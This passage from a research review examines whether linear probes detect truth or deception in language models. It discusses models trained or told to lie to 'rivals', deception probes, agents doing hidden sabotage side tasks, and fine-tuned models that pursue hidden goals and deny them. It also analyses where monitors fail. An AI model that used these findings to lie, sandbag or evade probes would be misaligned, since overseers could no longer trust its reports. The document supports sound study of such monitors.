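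Adding negated statements removes one alias but may leave others. Bürger and colleagues compared logistic regression with their own method, which classifies statements by t_G and allows for polarity. On new topics, the two were almost equally accurate, at 94.6% and 93.9%. They then applied both to replies that the model had written in role-play scenarios, such as an estate agent hiding a termite problem. Their method distinguished lies from honest replies with 94% accuracy, while logistic regression fell to 79%, a gap that the test on new topics had not revealed.

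### Models that err for Bob

Mallen and colleagues changed the model to create cases where its answer differs from the correct one. They fine-tuned eight models with up to 12 billion parameters on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions. Each of the resulting 96 "quirky" models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make a particular mistake when it contains Bob. In the addition set, the mistake is to accept a sum only if its first digit is one too high. When the prompt contains Bob, the model should therefore answer "True" to "357 + 214 = 671" and "False" to "357 + 214 = 571". Those answers are reversed when it contains Alice, but "357 + 214 = 572" is "False" with either name.

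Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's prompts, where truth and answer coincide, and tested them on Bob's. They trained one probe per layer and chose among the layers with a rule they call the Earliest Informative Layer. It selects the first layer *l* for which

AUROC(l) − 0.5 ≥ 0.95 × (best AUROC over all layers − 0.5)

with both AUROCs measured on Alice's prompts. If the best layer reaches 0.96, for example, the rule picks the first layer that reaches 0.937. It needs no labelled examples of Bob's mistakes, which is a practical advantage. However, they proposed the rule partly because middle layers had transferred better in these same models, so its success there isn't an independent test.

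They report the results as the share of a performance gap that a probe recovers:

share recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

All these AUROCs measure how well probe scores match the truth. The ceiling, 0.89, comes from a final-layer probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. The floor comes from a final-layer probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts, and it averaged 0.53 rather than 0 because Bob's answers are often correct.

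The best probes used logistic regression on contrast pairs, which reads the hidden state after an appended answer. They recovered 89% of this gap, an AUROC of about 0.85. When trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest, they recovered 75%, an AUROC of 0.79. At the last prompt position, before any answer, logistic regression recovered 81% and 68% in the same two tests. That is still most of the gap, so these probes mainly followed the truth rather than the answer the model was about to give.

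The reverse experiment supports this. Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts, then applied them to Alice's prompts, where the model answers correctly. The probes kept predicting Bob's labels. So the middle layers seem to contain both the truth and Bob's mistaken version, whoever the prompt names, and a probe can read either one depending on its training labels.

In later layers, transfer became less predictable, and some probes followed the model's output. But a final-layer probe trained with correct labels on Bob's prompts reached an AUROC of 0.862 on hard questions, compared with 0.867 for the same kind of probe on Alice's prompts. The transferred probes' failures in late layers therefore don't show that the model had discarded the truth.

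The outcome also depends somewhat on how the model learned to make errors. In most of these experiments, fine-tuning trained small add-on matrices and left the original weights unchanged. When fine-tuning changed all the weights, the share recovered by the best method on Bob's hard questions fell from 76% to 69%. The results might differ more for a model that learned to make errors throughout its training.

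### A game with a secret bit

In Jayabahu's secret-bit game, the system prompt states that an access flag is set to 0 or 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the other value, so the prescribed answer to a rival is always false, whereas Bob's answers partly overlap with the truth. In the main version, the model replies in the letter code described in the first section, and the code changes on every trial.

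Some models learned the game through reinforcement learning. They gained 1.5 points for giving a rival a false answer and lost 2 for a truthful one. With an ally, they gained 1 point for a truthful answer and lost 1 otherwise. Other models received no such training and were only instructed in the system prompt to lie to rivals.

Jayabahu then trained two logistic-regression probes at each layer to predict the secret bit from the hidden state at the last prompt position. The ally-trained probe learned only from ally trials, and the mixed probe learned from both ally and rival trials. Jayabahu tested both on the same held-out rival trials, about 150 per model.

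On ally trials, the secret bit and the prescribed answer are identical, so the ally-trained probe is equally a truth probe and a prescribed-answer probe. On rival trials, the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for the two labels sum to 1. This is because AUROC is the fraction of pairs, one from each class, that the probe orders correctly, and swapping the labels makes every correctly ordered pair wrong and every wrongly ordered pair correct.

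Suppose two rival trials with bit 1 score 0.2 and 0.7, and two with bit 0 score 0.6 and 0.9. A bit-1 trial scores higher in only one of the four pairs, 0.7 against 0.6, so the AUROC for truth is 0.25. For the prescribed answer, the bit-0 trials are the positive ones, and they score higher in the other three pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. If ties count as half, it always holds that

AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUROC for truth

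This identity follows from the labels alone. Jayabahu checked it on 751 combinations of model and layer and found no deviation beyond rounding error, which shows only that the software works. But the identity changes how we should read a very low score, because a truth probe that scores 0.01 on a lying model is also a prescribed-answer probe that scores 0.99.

### Near 0 and exactly 1 on the same trials

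The main result comes from Gemma-2-9B, a 42-layer model that lied to rivals on every evaluated trial after reinforcement learning. At the final layer, the ally-trained probe's AUROC averaged 0.006 over three separately trained copies of the model, while the mixed probe's was 1.000 in all three. Someone with only the ally-trained probe might conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth, even though the mixed probe recovered it perfectly from a weighted sum of the same hidden states.

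The table shows final-layer results for this and several other models:

| Model | False answers to rivals | AUROC, ally-trained probe | AUROC, mixed probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, reward-trained | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained with larger steps and batches | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reward-trained with corrected rewards | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed to lie | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
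| Gemma-2-9B, instructed to lie | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward-trained with the original recipe | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, reward-trained with the original recipe | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The mixed probe is not the ally-trained probe with its sign reversed. The cosine between the two directions was between 0.53 and 0.59 at the final layer of four reward-trained models, whereas a reversal would put it close to −1. A reversed probe would rank rival trials correctly, but it would fail on ally trials, which the mixed probe had to get right in training.

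The mixed probe also cannot work out the bit from the prescribed answer and the user's role alone. The bit equals the prescribed answer for allies and its opposite for rivals. If we code the bit and the answer as +1 or −1, and the role as +1 for an ally and −1 for a rival, the bit is the product of the answer and the role. No weighted sum of the answer and the role has the same sign as their product in all four cases. The hidden state must therefore contain the bit itself, or a combination of answer and role that is equivalent to it.

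The comparison does not isolate the effect of separating the labels, because the mixed probe was trained on 700 examples and the ally-trained probe on about 350, and Jayabahu didn't run a version with equal numbers. The identification argument implies that 350 more ally trials would not have settled what the probe reads, but they could still have changed its weights. The mixed probe was also trained on labelled examples of the kind of trial used to test it. The experiment establishes only that the bit remains linearly readable.

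### Models whose probes did not invert

The last two models in the table, Llama and Mistral, learned to ignore the bit when talking to rivals. Llama always answered 1 and Mistral always answered 0. The bit is 0 about half the time, so either answer is false on about half of the trials, which is why both models appear to lie about half the time. Jayabahu discovered these fixed answers by splitting the lie rate by the true bit.

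Their ally-trained probes ranked rival trials mostly in the right order. The two-component model from the section on building probes predicts this if the answer component tracks the emitted answer. An ally-trained probe contains both the concept direction and the answer direction. When the emitted answer is the same on every rival trial, the answer component adds the same constant to each trial's score, so only the concept component affects the ranking.

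These results don't establish whether the inverted probes follow the emitted answer or the prescribed one. The prescribed answer was the opposite of the truth in these two models as well, yet their probes didn't invert, which suggests that probes follow the emitted answer. But a model that never learned the rule for rivals may not represent the prescribed answer at all, in which case no probe could follow it. In the models that always obey, the two labels are identical. Separating them would require scoring the same probe against both labels on trials where the model errs, and Jayabahu doesn't report this comparison.

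Another exception also fits the two-component model. In a version of the game without the letter code, an instructed Mistral-7B lied to rivals on every trial, but the probe trained on its ally trials still scored 0.970. This model told allies the truth only 53% of the time, so the answer it gave was almost uncorrelated with the bit in the training data (ρ = 0.06). A difference-in-means probe would then give the answer direction hardly any weight, and using that direction would barely improve the fit of a logistic regression.

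Probes trained on ally data can also change from one reading to the other as the model is trained. Jayabahu fitted new probes on ally data at each saved checkpoint of three Llama-3.1-8B training runs. At the final layer, the AUROC stayed at 1.000 until the model was lying to rivals on more than 90% of trials. In one run, it was 0.828 at a lie rate of 95.9%, fell to 0.372 at 96.4%, and then dropped to 0. The truth and prescribed-answer labels were identical on ally trials throughout, so they can't explain when the change happened.

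Reward-trained models and models instructed to lie gave the same probe result when their behavior matched. In an early test on Llama-3.1-8B, the ally-trained probe scored 0.000 after reward training and at least 0.985 when the model had only been instructed to lie. This suggested that reward training teaches a model to hide the truth in a way that instructions don't. But the instructed model lied on only 73.5% of rival trials and also gave allies some false answers. Jayabahu then compared eight pairs of Gemma and Qwen models in which both members always told allies the truth and always lied to rivals, and the AUROC was 0.000 for all sixteen models.

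### Removing the direction of the answer token

The final layer always contains a direction that determines which of two fixed answer tokens the model prefers, as the previous section showed. Jayabahu tested whether the inverted probe reads this direction, using the version without the letter code, where the model answers with the digit 0 or 1. Jayabahu removed the difference between the two digits' unembedding weights from every hidden state, then fitted a new ally-trained probe to what was left. The AUROC stayed at 0.000 in the reward-trained Gemma-2-9B and went from 0.998 to 0.997 in the instructed Llama-3.1-8B.

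The Llama figure provides little evidence about inversion, because that probe hadn't inverted in the first place. The Gemma figure shows that the inversion doesn't depend on this one direction. A hidden state in Gemma-2-9B has 3,584 dimensions, so removing one direction leaves 3,583 in which the new probe may still be able to read the answer.

For example, suppose the answer component in the two-component model has a strength of 3, spread equally over two perpendicular directions, with about 2.12 in each. Removing one direction leaves an answer component of 2.12, still larger than the concept component of 1. A refitted difference-in-means probe, rescaled to length 1, then gives an average score of −1.49 to a true statement for which the language model will output "False", so the probe still follows the answer.

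The secret bit is also encoded redundantly. Jayabahu removed directions that carried the bit in the reward-trained Gemma model, training a new probe after each removal. After one removal, a new probe recovered the bit perfectly at both layers tested. After eight, a new probe still scored 0.997 at layer 24 but only 0.61 at layer 32, where probes trained on shuffled labels scored up to 0.58.

The random letters are a better control than the removal because, with a different pair on every trial, no fixed direction between two tokens corresponds to the answer. The ally-trained probe still scored 0.006, so it must have read something more abstract than a preference for a particular letter, such as whether the answer will mean 0 or 1. In the Mistral model from the table, one probe read the bit at the final layer (1.000) and another read which of the two letters the task prescribed (0.975), so the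 late layers contained more than the next token.

### Two perfect probes that disagree

Researchers often train a new probe for each prompt or model and compare the scores. A difference in scores can then come from the hidden states or from the probes' weights. Reusing one frozen probe rules out the weights as a cause because they stay fixed.

Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 wordings of an instruction to lie to rivals, or at least to consider it, without changing the model. One wording served as the reference for the frozen probe. On rival trials with the other 14, the frozen probe's AUROC stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. Newly trained ally probes ranged from 0.080 to 1.000 on the same trials, which, without the frozen probe's results, would look as if some instructions reverse the model's representation of truth.

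The two probes differed most under an instruction to lie on every rival request. Both classified held-out ally trials with 100% accuracy, but on rival trials the new probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. This illustrates the identification argument, since two sets of weights fit the aliased labels equally well and validation on ally trials gives no reason to prefer either.

How often the model lied didn't explain the spread in probe scores. Two of the instructions produced lies on 80.3% and 80.5% of rival trials, but the newly trained probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

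The frozen probe's good results may depend on which instruction was chosen as the reference. A new probe trained on the reference instruction already ranked rival trials by truth, with an AUROC of 0.998. If the reference had been the instruction whose probe scored 0.080, the frozen probe might have ranked rival trials in reverse under many of the other wordings too. Jayabahu didn't test other references.

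### When the labels agree most of the time

Aliasing is often partial. Probes for deception usually learn to tell an honest instruction from a deceptive one, and their label matches "the model lies" only as far as the model obeys. If half of the examples have each instruction and the deceptive one always calls for a false answer, Jayabahu shows that the two labels agree on a fraction

½ × [(1 − lie rate under the honest instruction) + lie rate under the deceptive instruction]

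In one test, Llama-3.1-8B lied on 11.8% of trials when instructed to be honest and on 68.8% when instructed to deceive. The label for the instruction and the label for whether the model lied therefore agreed on ½ × (0.882 + 0.688) = 78.5% of the examples. Gemma-2-9B followed both instructions every time, so its labels agreed on every example.

Gemma disobeyed a deceptive instruction, given in five wordings, often enough for a partial test of whether probes detect the instruction or the lie. Jayabahu trained probes on four wordings to detect the instruction and tested them on the fifth. At layers 24 and 32, the AUROC was at least 0.974, whichever wording was held out. If these probes detected lying, they should also separate trials where the model obeyed and lied from trials where it disobeyed and told the truth. Only two wordings had at least 25 trials of each kind. At the final layer, the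 AUROC was 0.607 for one and 0.080 for the other, so the probes did not reliably detect lying.

### When the model has to work out the bit

In the main game, the system prompt states the bit. The mixed probe in the reward-trained Gemma model reached 1.000 by layer 4, so it may just be reading the bit that attention has copied from the prompt to the last position. This seriously limits the result, because a monitor needs to detect what a model has inferred or remembered, and anyone could find a stated value by searching the prompt.

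Jayabahu therefore designed a version in which the model has to infer the bit. For example, a prompt might say that queue P holds 74 items, queue Q holds 21, and the bit is 1 if P holds fewer than Q. In other prompts, the rule uses "more" instead, and either queue may be the longer one, so neither the numbers nor the rule alone predicts the bit. In an instructed Gemma-2-9B, probes could read which queue was longer and which rule applied at layers 8 and 16, each with an AUROC of 1.000. The mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, which suggests that the model combined the two facts somewhere after layer 16.

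A control probe trained only on the "more" rule shows how easily a probe could have taken a shortcut. Under that rule, "P is longer" and "the bit is 1" are the same label. The control probe scored 1.000 at layer 8, but on prompts with the "fewer" rule it scored 0.000 at layers 16 and 20. The probe trained on both rules scored between 0.93 and 0.98 from layer 28 on when applied unchanged to prompts with other subjects and wordings.

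Probe scores in the inferred version don't fall to near zero as they do in the main game. The ally-trained probe's score fell to 0.374 at layer 40 in one Gemma run and to 0.285 in an instructed Qwen2.5-14B. These models lied on only 55% and 64% of rival trials, respectively, and also gave allies some wrong answers. Three attempts to teach a model this version by reinforcement learning failed.

The direction for a stated bit also isn't a general truth direction. When Jayabahu applied the mixed probe from the reward-trained Gemma model unchanged to inferred bits in the same model, its AUROC fell as low as 0.282. A new probe trained on inferred bits reached 1.000 by layer 24. The truth was therefore there, although it would have seemed missing or reversed from the first probe's results alone.

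### Middle layers and late layers

In both the quirky models and the secret-bit game, probes trained where the model answers truthfully usually follow the truth in the middle layers, even when the model is about to say something else. In later layers, they can follow the model's answer instead. In both studies, a probe trained on correct labels from the untruthful context still recovers the truth at the final layer.

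The change was much sharper in the secret-bit game. In one copy of the reward-trained Gemma model, the ally-trained probe's score had fallen to 0.354 at layer 26 of 42 and was 0.008 at layer 27. In the Llama model that lied to every rival, the probe scored 1.000 only at layers 10 to 13 of 32 and had reached 0.000 by layer 18. In the corresponding Qwen model, it fell from 1.000 at layer 24 of 48 to 0.000 at layer 40, which is roughly the relative depth at which a probe could best read the coming answer in Qwen3-4B. The drop also fits the previous section's prediction that a refitted "truth" probe switches from tracking the concept to tracking the answer once the answer component becomes larger than the concept component.

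No fixed layer is safe for every alias, though. Choosing an early layer can help against an answer that forms late, but not against a feature that the model computes before the concept. With negated statements, for example, truth probes inverted in the early layers. The Earliest Informative Layer rule would choose layer 4 or earlier, because a probe trained on affirmative facts is already almost perfect on such facts at layer 4, but that probe ranks negated facts in reverse.

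### Training without labelled lies

Training on both contexts requires examples where the model lies and someone knows the truth. In the secret-bit game, the researcher sets the bit and can produce as many lies as needed. A developer whose model has never been caught lying has none. Jayabahu acknowledges that the results don't show how to identify a truth probe without such examples. A developer could instruct the model to lie and label those answers, but the shifts between prompts show that a probe trained on one kind of lie may not work on another.

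Mallen and colleagues also point out that a model might never use the truth to produce its answers and might instead rely on something that matches the truth wherever people can check it. The two would then agree on every labelled example, and to add an example where they disagree, a developer would need to know an answer that nobody can verify.

They also tried a method that needs no labelled lies. It records the scores of the probes at every layer on Alice's easy questions, learns which combinations of scores are normal, and flags prompts whose combination is unusual. With logistic-regression probes, it distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an average AUROC of 0.94. The detector seems to respond to more than traces of Bob's name, because it did worst, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.85, on the three question sets where the model had learned little difference between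 Alice's answers and Bob's. The method can flag a suspicious answer, but it doesn't show what the correct answer is.

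## What have probes for deception, refusal and correctness turned out to read?

To train a deception probe without having caught a model lying, developers can instruct the model to be dishonest and train the probe on its hidden states. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built a probe this way in 2025, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes and retests it.

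### Deception probes trained on instructions

Each contrast pair uses two system prompts. One tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other a deceptive person doing the same. The researchers insert the same reply after both prompts, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", rather than letting the model write its own. They then fit a logistic regression to predict from the reply's hidden states which prompt came before it.

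Both replies contain the same words, so the probe can't tell them apart by the emitted answer or the statement's truth. But the labels come only from the instruction, and if the inserted statement is true, the "deceptive" example doesn't contain a lie. The probe may therefore read the instruction rather than a lie or an answer.

Natarajan and colleagues leave out the last five tokens of each reply, so the probe gets "The blue whale is the" but not "largest". They want it to learn from the model's intent rather than from whether the stated fact is true. Truth alone couldn't predict the label, but the last tokens could reveal a mismatch between the statement and the prompt, since a true statement fits the honest prompt but not the deceptive one. Leaving them out removes this clue, but the probe could still use the model's upcoming answer, because a model that follows the deceptive prompt may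 already be predicting "smallest".

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 such probes on Gemma-2-9B to find out what determines how well they work, varying the prompt pair, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, the layer for 2.7%, the facts for 2.5% and the tokens for 0.6%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the prompts accounted for 71.0%. These shares depend on the options compared. On Gemma, the researchers tried only layers 20, 25 and 31, and because none of their token selections covered the whole reply, the figures don't show how much the last five tokens matter.

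Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect deceptive intent rather than content. The small effect of the facts does suggest that content matters little. But changing the prompt also changes the instruction, so the prompts would also dominate if the probes detected the instruction, as the probes in Jayabahu's secret-bit game seemed to.

Tests on other kinds of deception help show whether the probes read the instruction or the lie. Natarajan and colleagues applied the probes to ten datasets of the model's own replies. The table shows five of them, with the default prompts and the best of several prompt pairs written for particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure.

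| Test dataset | AUROC, default prompts | AUROC, best specialised prompts |
|---|---|---|
| A game in which the prompt tells the model to lie | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Repeating an earlier lie about a known fact | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberate underperformance on a test | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying about a known fact under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |

The default probe did best where the prompt explicitly tells the model to lie, as it does in training. On lies under pressure, it scored below 0.5, so more often than not it rated an honest reply as more deceptive than a lie. Both results fit a probe that reads the instruction to lie. They would also fit a model that represents different kinds of deception differently, which is how Natarajan and colleagues interpret them. The gains from specialised prompts are somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the best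 prompts using the test results.

The approach has also had better results. Natarajan and colleagues report that the original probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues scored above 0.96 on concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance. These scenarios are very different from statements about whales, so the probe had probably learned something more general than the wording of two prompts. Probes that Natarajan and colleagues trained on each test dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The hidden states therefore contain information that separates honest from deceptive replies, although that information could be specific to each dataset.

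### When the instructed answer is readable in every condition

Long and colleagues also used instructions, but trained their probes to predict the True/False answer that the instruction calls for. They read the hidden state just before the answer and fitted separate probes for neutral, truthful and deceptive instructions. According to Tiwari and colleagues, linear probes could predict the instructed answer in all three conditions, with accuracy peaking around layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B and layer 21 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B.

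These probes may be reading the truth label rather than an answer the model has prepared. Under the deceptive instruction, the prescribed answer is always the opposite of the truth, so a truth probe with its sign reversed would predict it perfectly. Long and colleagues trained a new probe for each condition, so the sign could differ between conditions, and a readable truth label would be enough to produce the result in all three.

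The instruction never varies within a condition, so it can't explain the result as it could with instruction-pair probes. To separate truth from the prescribed answer, researchers would have to train a probe under one instruction and apply it unchanged under the other. They could separate the prescribed answer from the emitted one using cases where the model disobeyed. There are many such cases in the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues, where Gemma-2-9B still gave the factually correct answer to 40% of statements when told to answer incorrectly.

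### Asking the model whether it told the truth

Another way to detect lies is to ask the model about its previous reply and read the hidden state at that point with a probe. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) introduces a dataset of 163,016 conversations for training such probes to detect statements that the model believes to be false.

About three-quarters of the conversations end with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and the reply "Yes" or "No". The earlier answer can be honest or deceptive and the reply true or false, in all four combinations. "Yes" is a lie after a deceptive answer and true after an honest one, while "No" is the reverse. To get all four cases right, the probe therefore has to combine information about the earlier answer and the final word, because neither is enough alone.

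When using a probe, Hollinsworth and colleagues often append both possible replies in turn and compute a contrast score. For the question "Did you respond truthfully?", this is

contrast score = probe score after "Yes." − probe score after "No."

A high score means that "Yes" looks more like a lie than "No" does.

The simplest of the probes compared averages the outputs of linear probes at six layers. The most flexible, the axial probe, is a small transformer with 7 to 8 million weights that combines information from many tokens and layers. Because the axial probe can do more computing of its own, its success is weaker evidence that the model had already represented a falsehood in a simple form.

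The SHADE-Arena test gives an AI agent a task to do with software tools. In half the episodes, the agent also receives instructions for a hidden side task that the user didn't ask for. After every step, Hollinsworth and colleagues ask whether the agent did anything the user had not requested. Their best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the strongest language model monitoring the agent's visible actions.

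The instruction is a possible alias here as well, since only the dishonest episodes contain the side task. But the test includes a useful control, because steps from those episodes count as honest until the agent starts on the side task. For the agent Kimi K3, there were 9,482 steps from honest episodes and 3,915 of these early steps. A detector that recognised only the side-task instruction would rank every dishonest step above the honest episodes and tie with the early steps. Its AUROC would be

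(9,482 + ½ × 3,915) / (9,482 + 3,915) ≈ 0.85

The axial probe scored 0.98 on Kimi K3, so it must have read more than the instruction. The average of linear probes scored 0.89, not much better than a hypothetical detector that reads only the instruction. But on the other large models, the linear probes scored within 0.05 of the axial probe.

The agent's actions are visible in the text, so these results don't require the probe to find anything hidden. For a harder test, Hollinsworth and colleagues used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Each version also denied goals it did not have, and these truthful denials look like its lies about its own goal.

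### Could the score be the coming self-report?

After the question "Did you respond truthfully?", the model already assigns a higher probability to either "Yes" or "No". As with other pairs of appended answers, the hidden states may encode whether the appended answer is the more probable one, so a probe could get a good contrast score just by reading which answer the model was about to give.

Hollinsworth and colleagues measured this preference directly as log P("No") − log P("Yes") and used it as a baseline called the self-report logit. The table compares it with the axial probe on the hidden-goal models. They first removed the model's written reasoning from the conversation so that neither method could read the goal there. The last two columns show the share of lies each method catches when it wrongly flags at most 2% of honest denials.

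| Hidden behaviour | AUROC, probe | AUROC, self-report | Lies caught, probe | Lies caught, self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotes a fictional cloud company | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% | 89% |
| Steers users towards animal welfare | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% | 35% |
| Overpraises Anthropic researchers' ideas | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% | 7% |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% | 28% |
| Promotes itself in comparisons | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% | 43% |
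| Assumes that the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% | 61% |
| Assumes that the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% | 74% |
| Gets mathematics wrong in English only | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% | 6% |
| Median | 0.91 | 0.91 | 40% | 39% |

In this test, the probe detects lies about as well as the model's upcoming answer does, since the medians are almost identical. The average of linear probes does nearly as well, with a median AUROC of 0.90.

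But the individual rows differ too much for the probe to be an exact copy of the self-report. For the model that overpraises Anthropic researchers' ideas, the probe caught 129 of 306 lies and the self-report caught 21. For the two models that make assumptions about the user's gender, the self-report was much better. The probe might still read the self-report imperfectly and combine it with other information. Comparing lies with honest denials that have the same self-report logit would test this, since a probe that still separated them would have to be using other information.

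The two methods also did about equally well when Hollinsworth and colleagues pressured models to change their answers to multiple-choice questions. They first confirmed each model's belief by getting the same answer ten times out of ten, then gave it a hint pointing to another option. From Qwen3.5-9B upwards, both the axial probe and the self-report distinguished almost perfectly between final answers that matched the earlier belief and those that didn't. On three other models, including the smallest Qwen model, the probe was better.

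The side-task tests give clearer evidence that probes can do more than predict the self-report. For each of the three largest agents, the best probe caught more side-task steps than the self-report did when both were set to flag 1% of honest steps.

A probe that only read the coming self-report should fail when there is no follow-up question. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested seven of the hidden-goal models without one, and the axial probe reached a median AUROC of 0.94, so its score did not come from a reply to the follow-up. Linear probes at single layers reached medians of 0.74 to 0.86 at the four deepest layers tested. An earlier probe by Cooney and colleagues, which reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?", had reached 0.75. However, the test without the follow-up still included the model's reasoning, and the researchers had kept only lies whose reasoning revealed the hidden goal,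 so the axial probe may have read the goal from the reasoning.

The score does not depend only on what the model denies. The model that promotes a cloud company has this goal when the system prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer, but not when the user is on the free tier. The axial probe separated the model's denials from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.997 in the enterprise setting and 0.745 in the free setting. At the threshold that caught 94% of enterprise lies, the probe flagged 2% of free-tier denials, so it was not merely recognising the company's name.

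The mathematics model remains hard to interpret. AUROC for this model rose from 0.63 to 0.93 when the conversation included an earlier example of it answering a mathematics question wrongly. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that without this example, the model may not believe it has the hidden goal, so its denial would not be a lie. That is possible, but the example also adds evidence against the denial to the conversation, which makes the lie easier to detect.

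### Correct answers and answers the model endorses

A correctness probe is applied after the model has answered, so it may be tracking whether the model would judge its answer correct, rather than whether the answer is correct. Suppose a model answers "197" to "What is 14 × 14?" and would say "Yes" if asked whether this is correct. A probe that tracks correctness should give the answer a low score, but one that tracks the model's own judgement would give it a high score.

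Lu collected cases like this by sampling eight answers to each question and keeping one correct and one wrong answer where the model had given both. The model then judged each answer in a separate prompt. Lu kept only pairs in which the probability of "Yes" was at least 70% or at most 30% for both answers. This gives four groups:

| | The model endorses it | The model rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | A | B |
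| Wrong answer | C | D |

Correctness and self-judgement usually agree. They disagree when the model gives a correct answer but judges it wrong, or gives a wrong answer but judges it correct. A correctness probe should score the first case higher, while a self-judgement probe should score the second higher.

Lu took the hidden state at the end of the answer, before the model saw the judgement question, and computed two directions from the average hidden states of the four groups:

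w_judgement = ½[(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)]

w_correctness = ½[(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)]

Each direction compares groups that differ in one label but share the other. The directions sum to μ_A − μ_D, the mixed direction a researcher would get from the usual cases alone.

Lu then computed the directions on mathematics questions and applied them unchanged to questions about film actors, and vice versa. The table shows each direction's AUROC for the label it is named after, measured on B and C and averaged over layers between 40% and 80% of the network's depth.

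| Model | Judgement, mathematics to films | Correctness, mathematics to films | Judgement, films to mathematics | Correctness, films to mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.750 | 0.300 | 0.670 | 0.368 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.823 | 0.222 | 0.572 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.708 | 0.286 | 0.781 | 0.215 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.928 | 0.167 | 0.776 | 0.441 |

The judgement direction transferred in every case, while the correctness direction tended to rank wrong answers the model endorsed above correct ones it rejected. Both directions were close to chance in early layers and separated in the middle and later layers. An ordinary difference in means between all correct and all wrong answers also followed self-judgement, although Lu built it without the judgement labels. It ranked endorsed wrong answers above rejected correct ones with an AUROC of 0.567 to 0.874.

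Oddly, the correctness direction is reversed rather than just useless. This may be because Lu treats self-judgement as a yes-or-no label, while the model's confidence can vary within each group. For example, if the self-judgement component averages 1 in A, 0.7 in C, −0.6 in B and −1 in D, the "correctness" direction contains ½[(1 − 0.7) + (−0.6 + 1)] = 0.35 of self-judgement. If the hidden state encodes correctness only weakly, this remainder could be enough to make C score higher than B.

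The difference between the directions remained after Lu controlled for how likely the model was to produce each answer and how long the answer was. It also appeared when Lu applied the directions to two other sets of questions, MMLU and TruthfulQA, although it disappeared under the controls in one of the 16 comparisons.

The correctness direction predicted correctness better than chance in only one of eight tests within a single subject. In that test, Lu trained it on some mathematics questions and tested it on others, using Llama-3.1-8B. In the other seven, its AUROC was below 0.5.

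The hidden states may still contain information about correctness. Lu tested directions built from averages, and training a probe to predict correctness on all four groups might produce a better one. The four groups also come from questions on which the model gives both right and wrong answers, so they don't show how often correctness and self-judgement disagree in ordinary use. But a monitor that follows self-judgement will miss errors that the model confidently judges to be correct.

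### Knowing that a problem has no solution

*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, July 2026) uses impossible mathematics problems to separate a model's knowledge from its stated answers. One problem asks how many licence plates have two different letters, but also requires the letters to be the same. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1,170 despite the contradiction. A probe for solvability classified the problem as unsolvable, while a probe for the model's stated verdict predicted that the model would treat it as solvable.

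Xiros and colleagues used 313 solvable problems and 1,102 unsolvable variants, made by removing information or adding contradictions. They trained the knowledge probe to predict whether the problem was solvable, and the statement probe to predict whether another language model judged that the response had treated it as solvable. Both probes used the same kind of hidden states, sampled at 20 points in each response. The two probes' labels differ whenever a response makes up a solution to an unsolvable problem.

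They also added a hint to the prompt that the problem might be unsolvable, or, more strongly, that it probably was. If the knowledge probe's prediction depends on the problem and not the hint, it should stay the same. The table gives each probe's AUROC and how often its prediction changed on unsolvable problems under the stronger hint, including cases where both probes' predictions changed.

| Model | AUROC, knowledge | AUROC, statement | Changed, knowledge | Changed, statement |
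|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.655 | 0.844 | 30% | 53% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.728 | 0.902 | 18% | 46% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.790 | 0.831 | 20% | 41% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.872 | 0.937 | 28% | 64% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.824 | 0.850 | 22% | 39% |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 0.851 | 0.929 | 26% | 56% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.814 | 0.884 | 15% | 62% |

In every model, the hint changed the statement probe's prediction much more often than the knowledge probe's. Xiros and colleagues conclude that prompts mainly change the model's stated answer, not its knowledge. The difference supports this distinction, but the knowledge probe is not independent of the prompt. Its prediction changed in 15% to 30% of cases, although the problems were the same. Some of these changes may be noise, since the model wrote a new response each time.

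The two directions also overlap, with cosines ranging from 0.255 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.647 for Qwen3-30B-Instruct. On unsolvable problems, the probes' scores were more closely correlated when the model answered that there was no solution than when it made one up.

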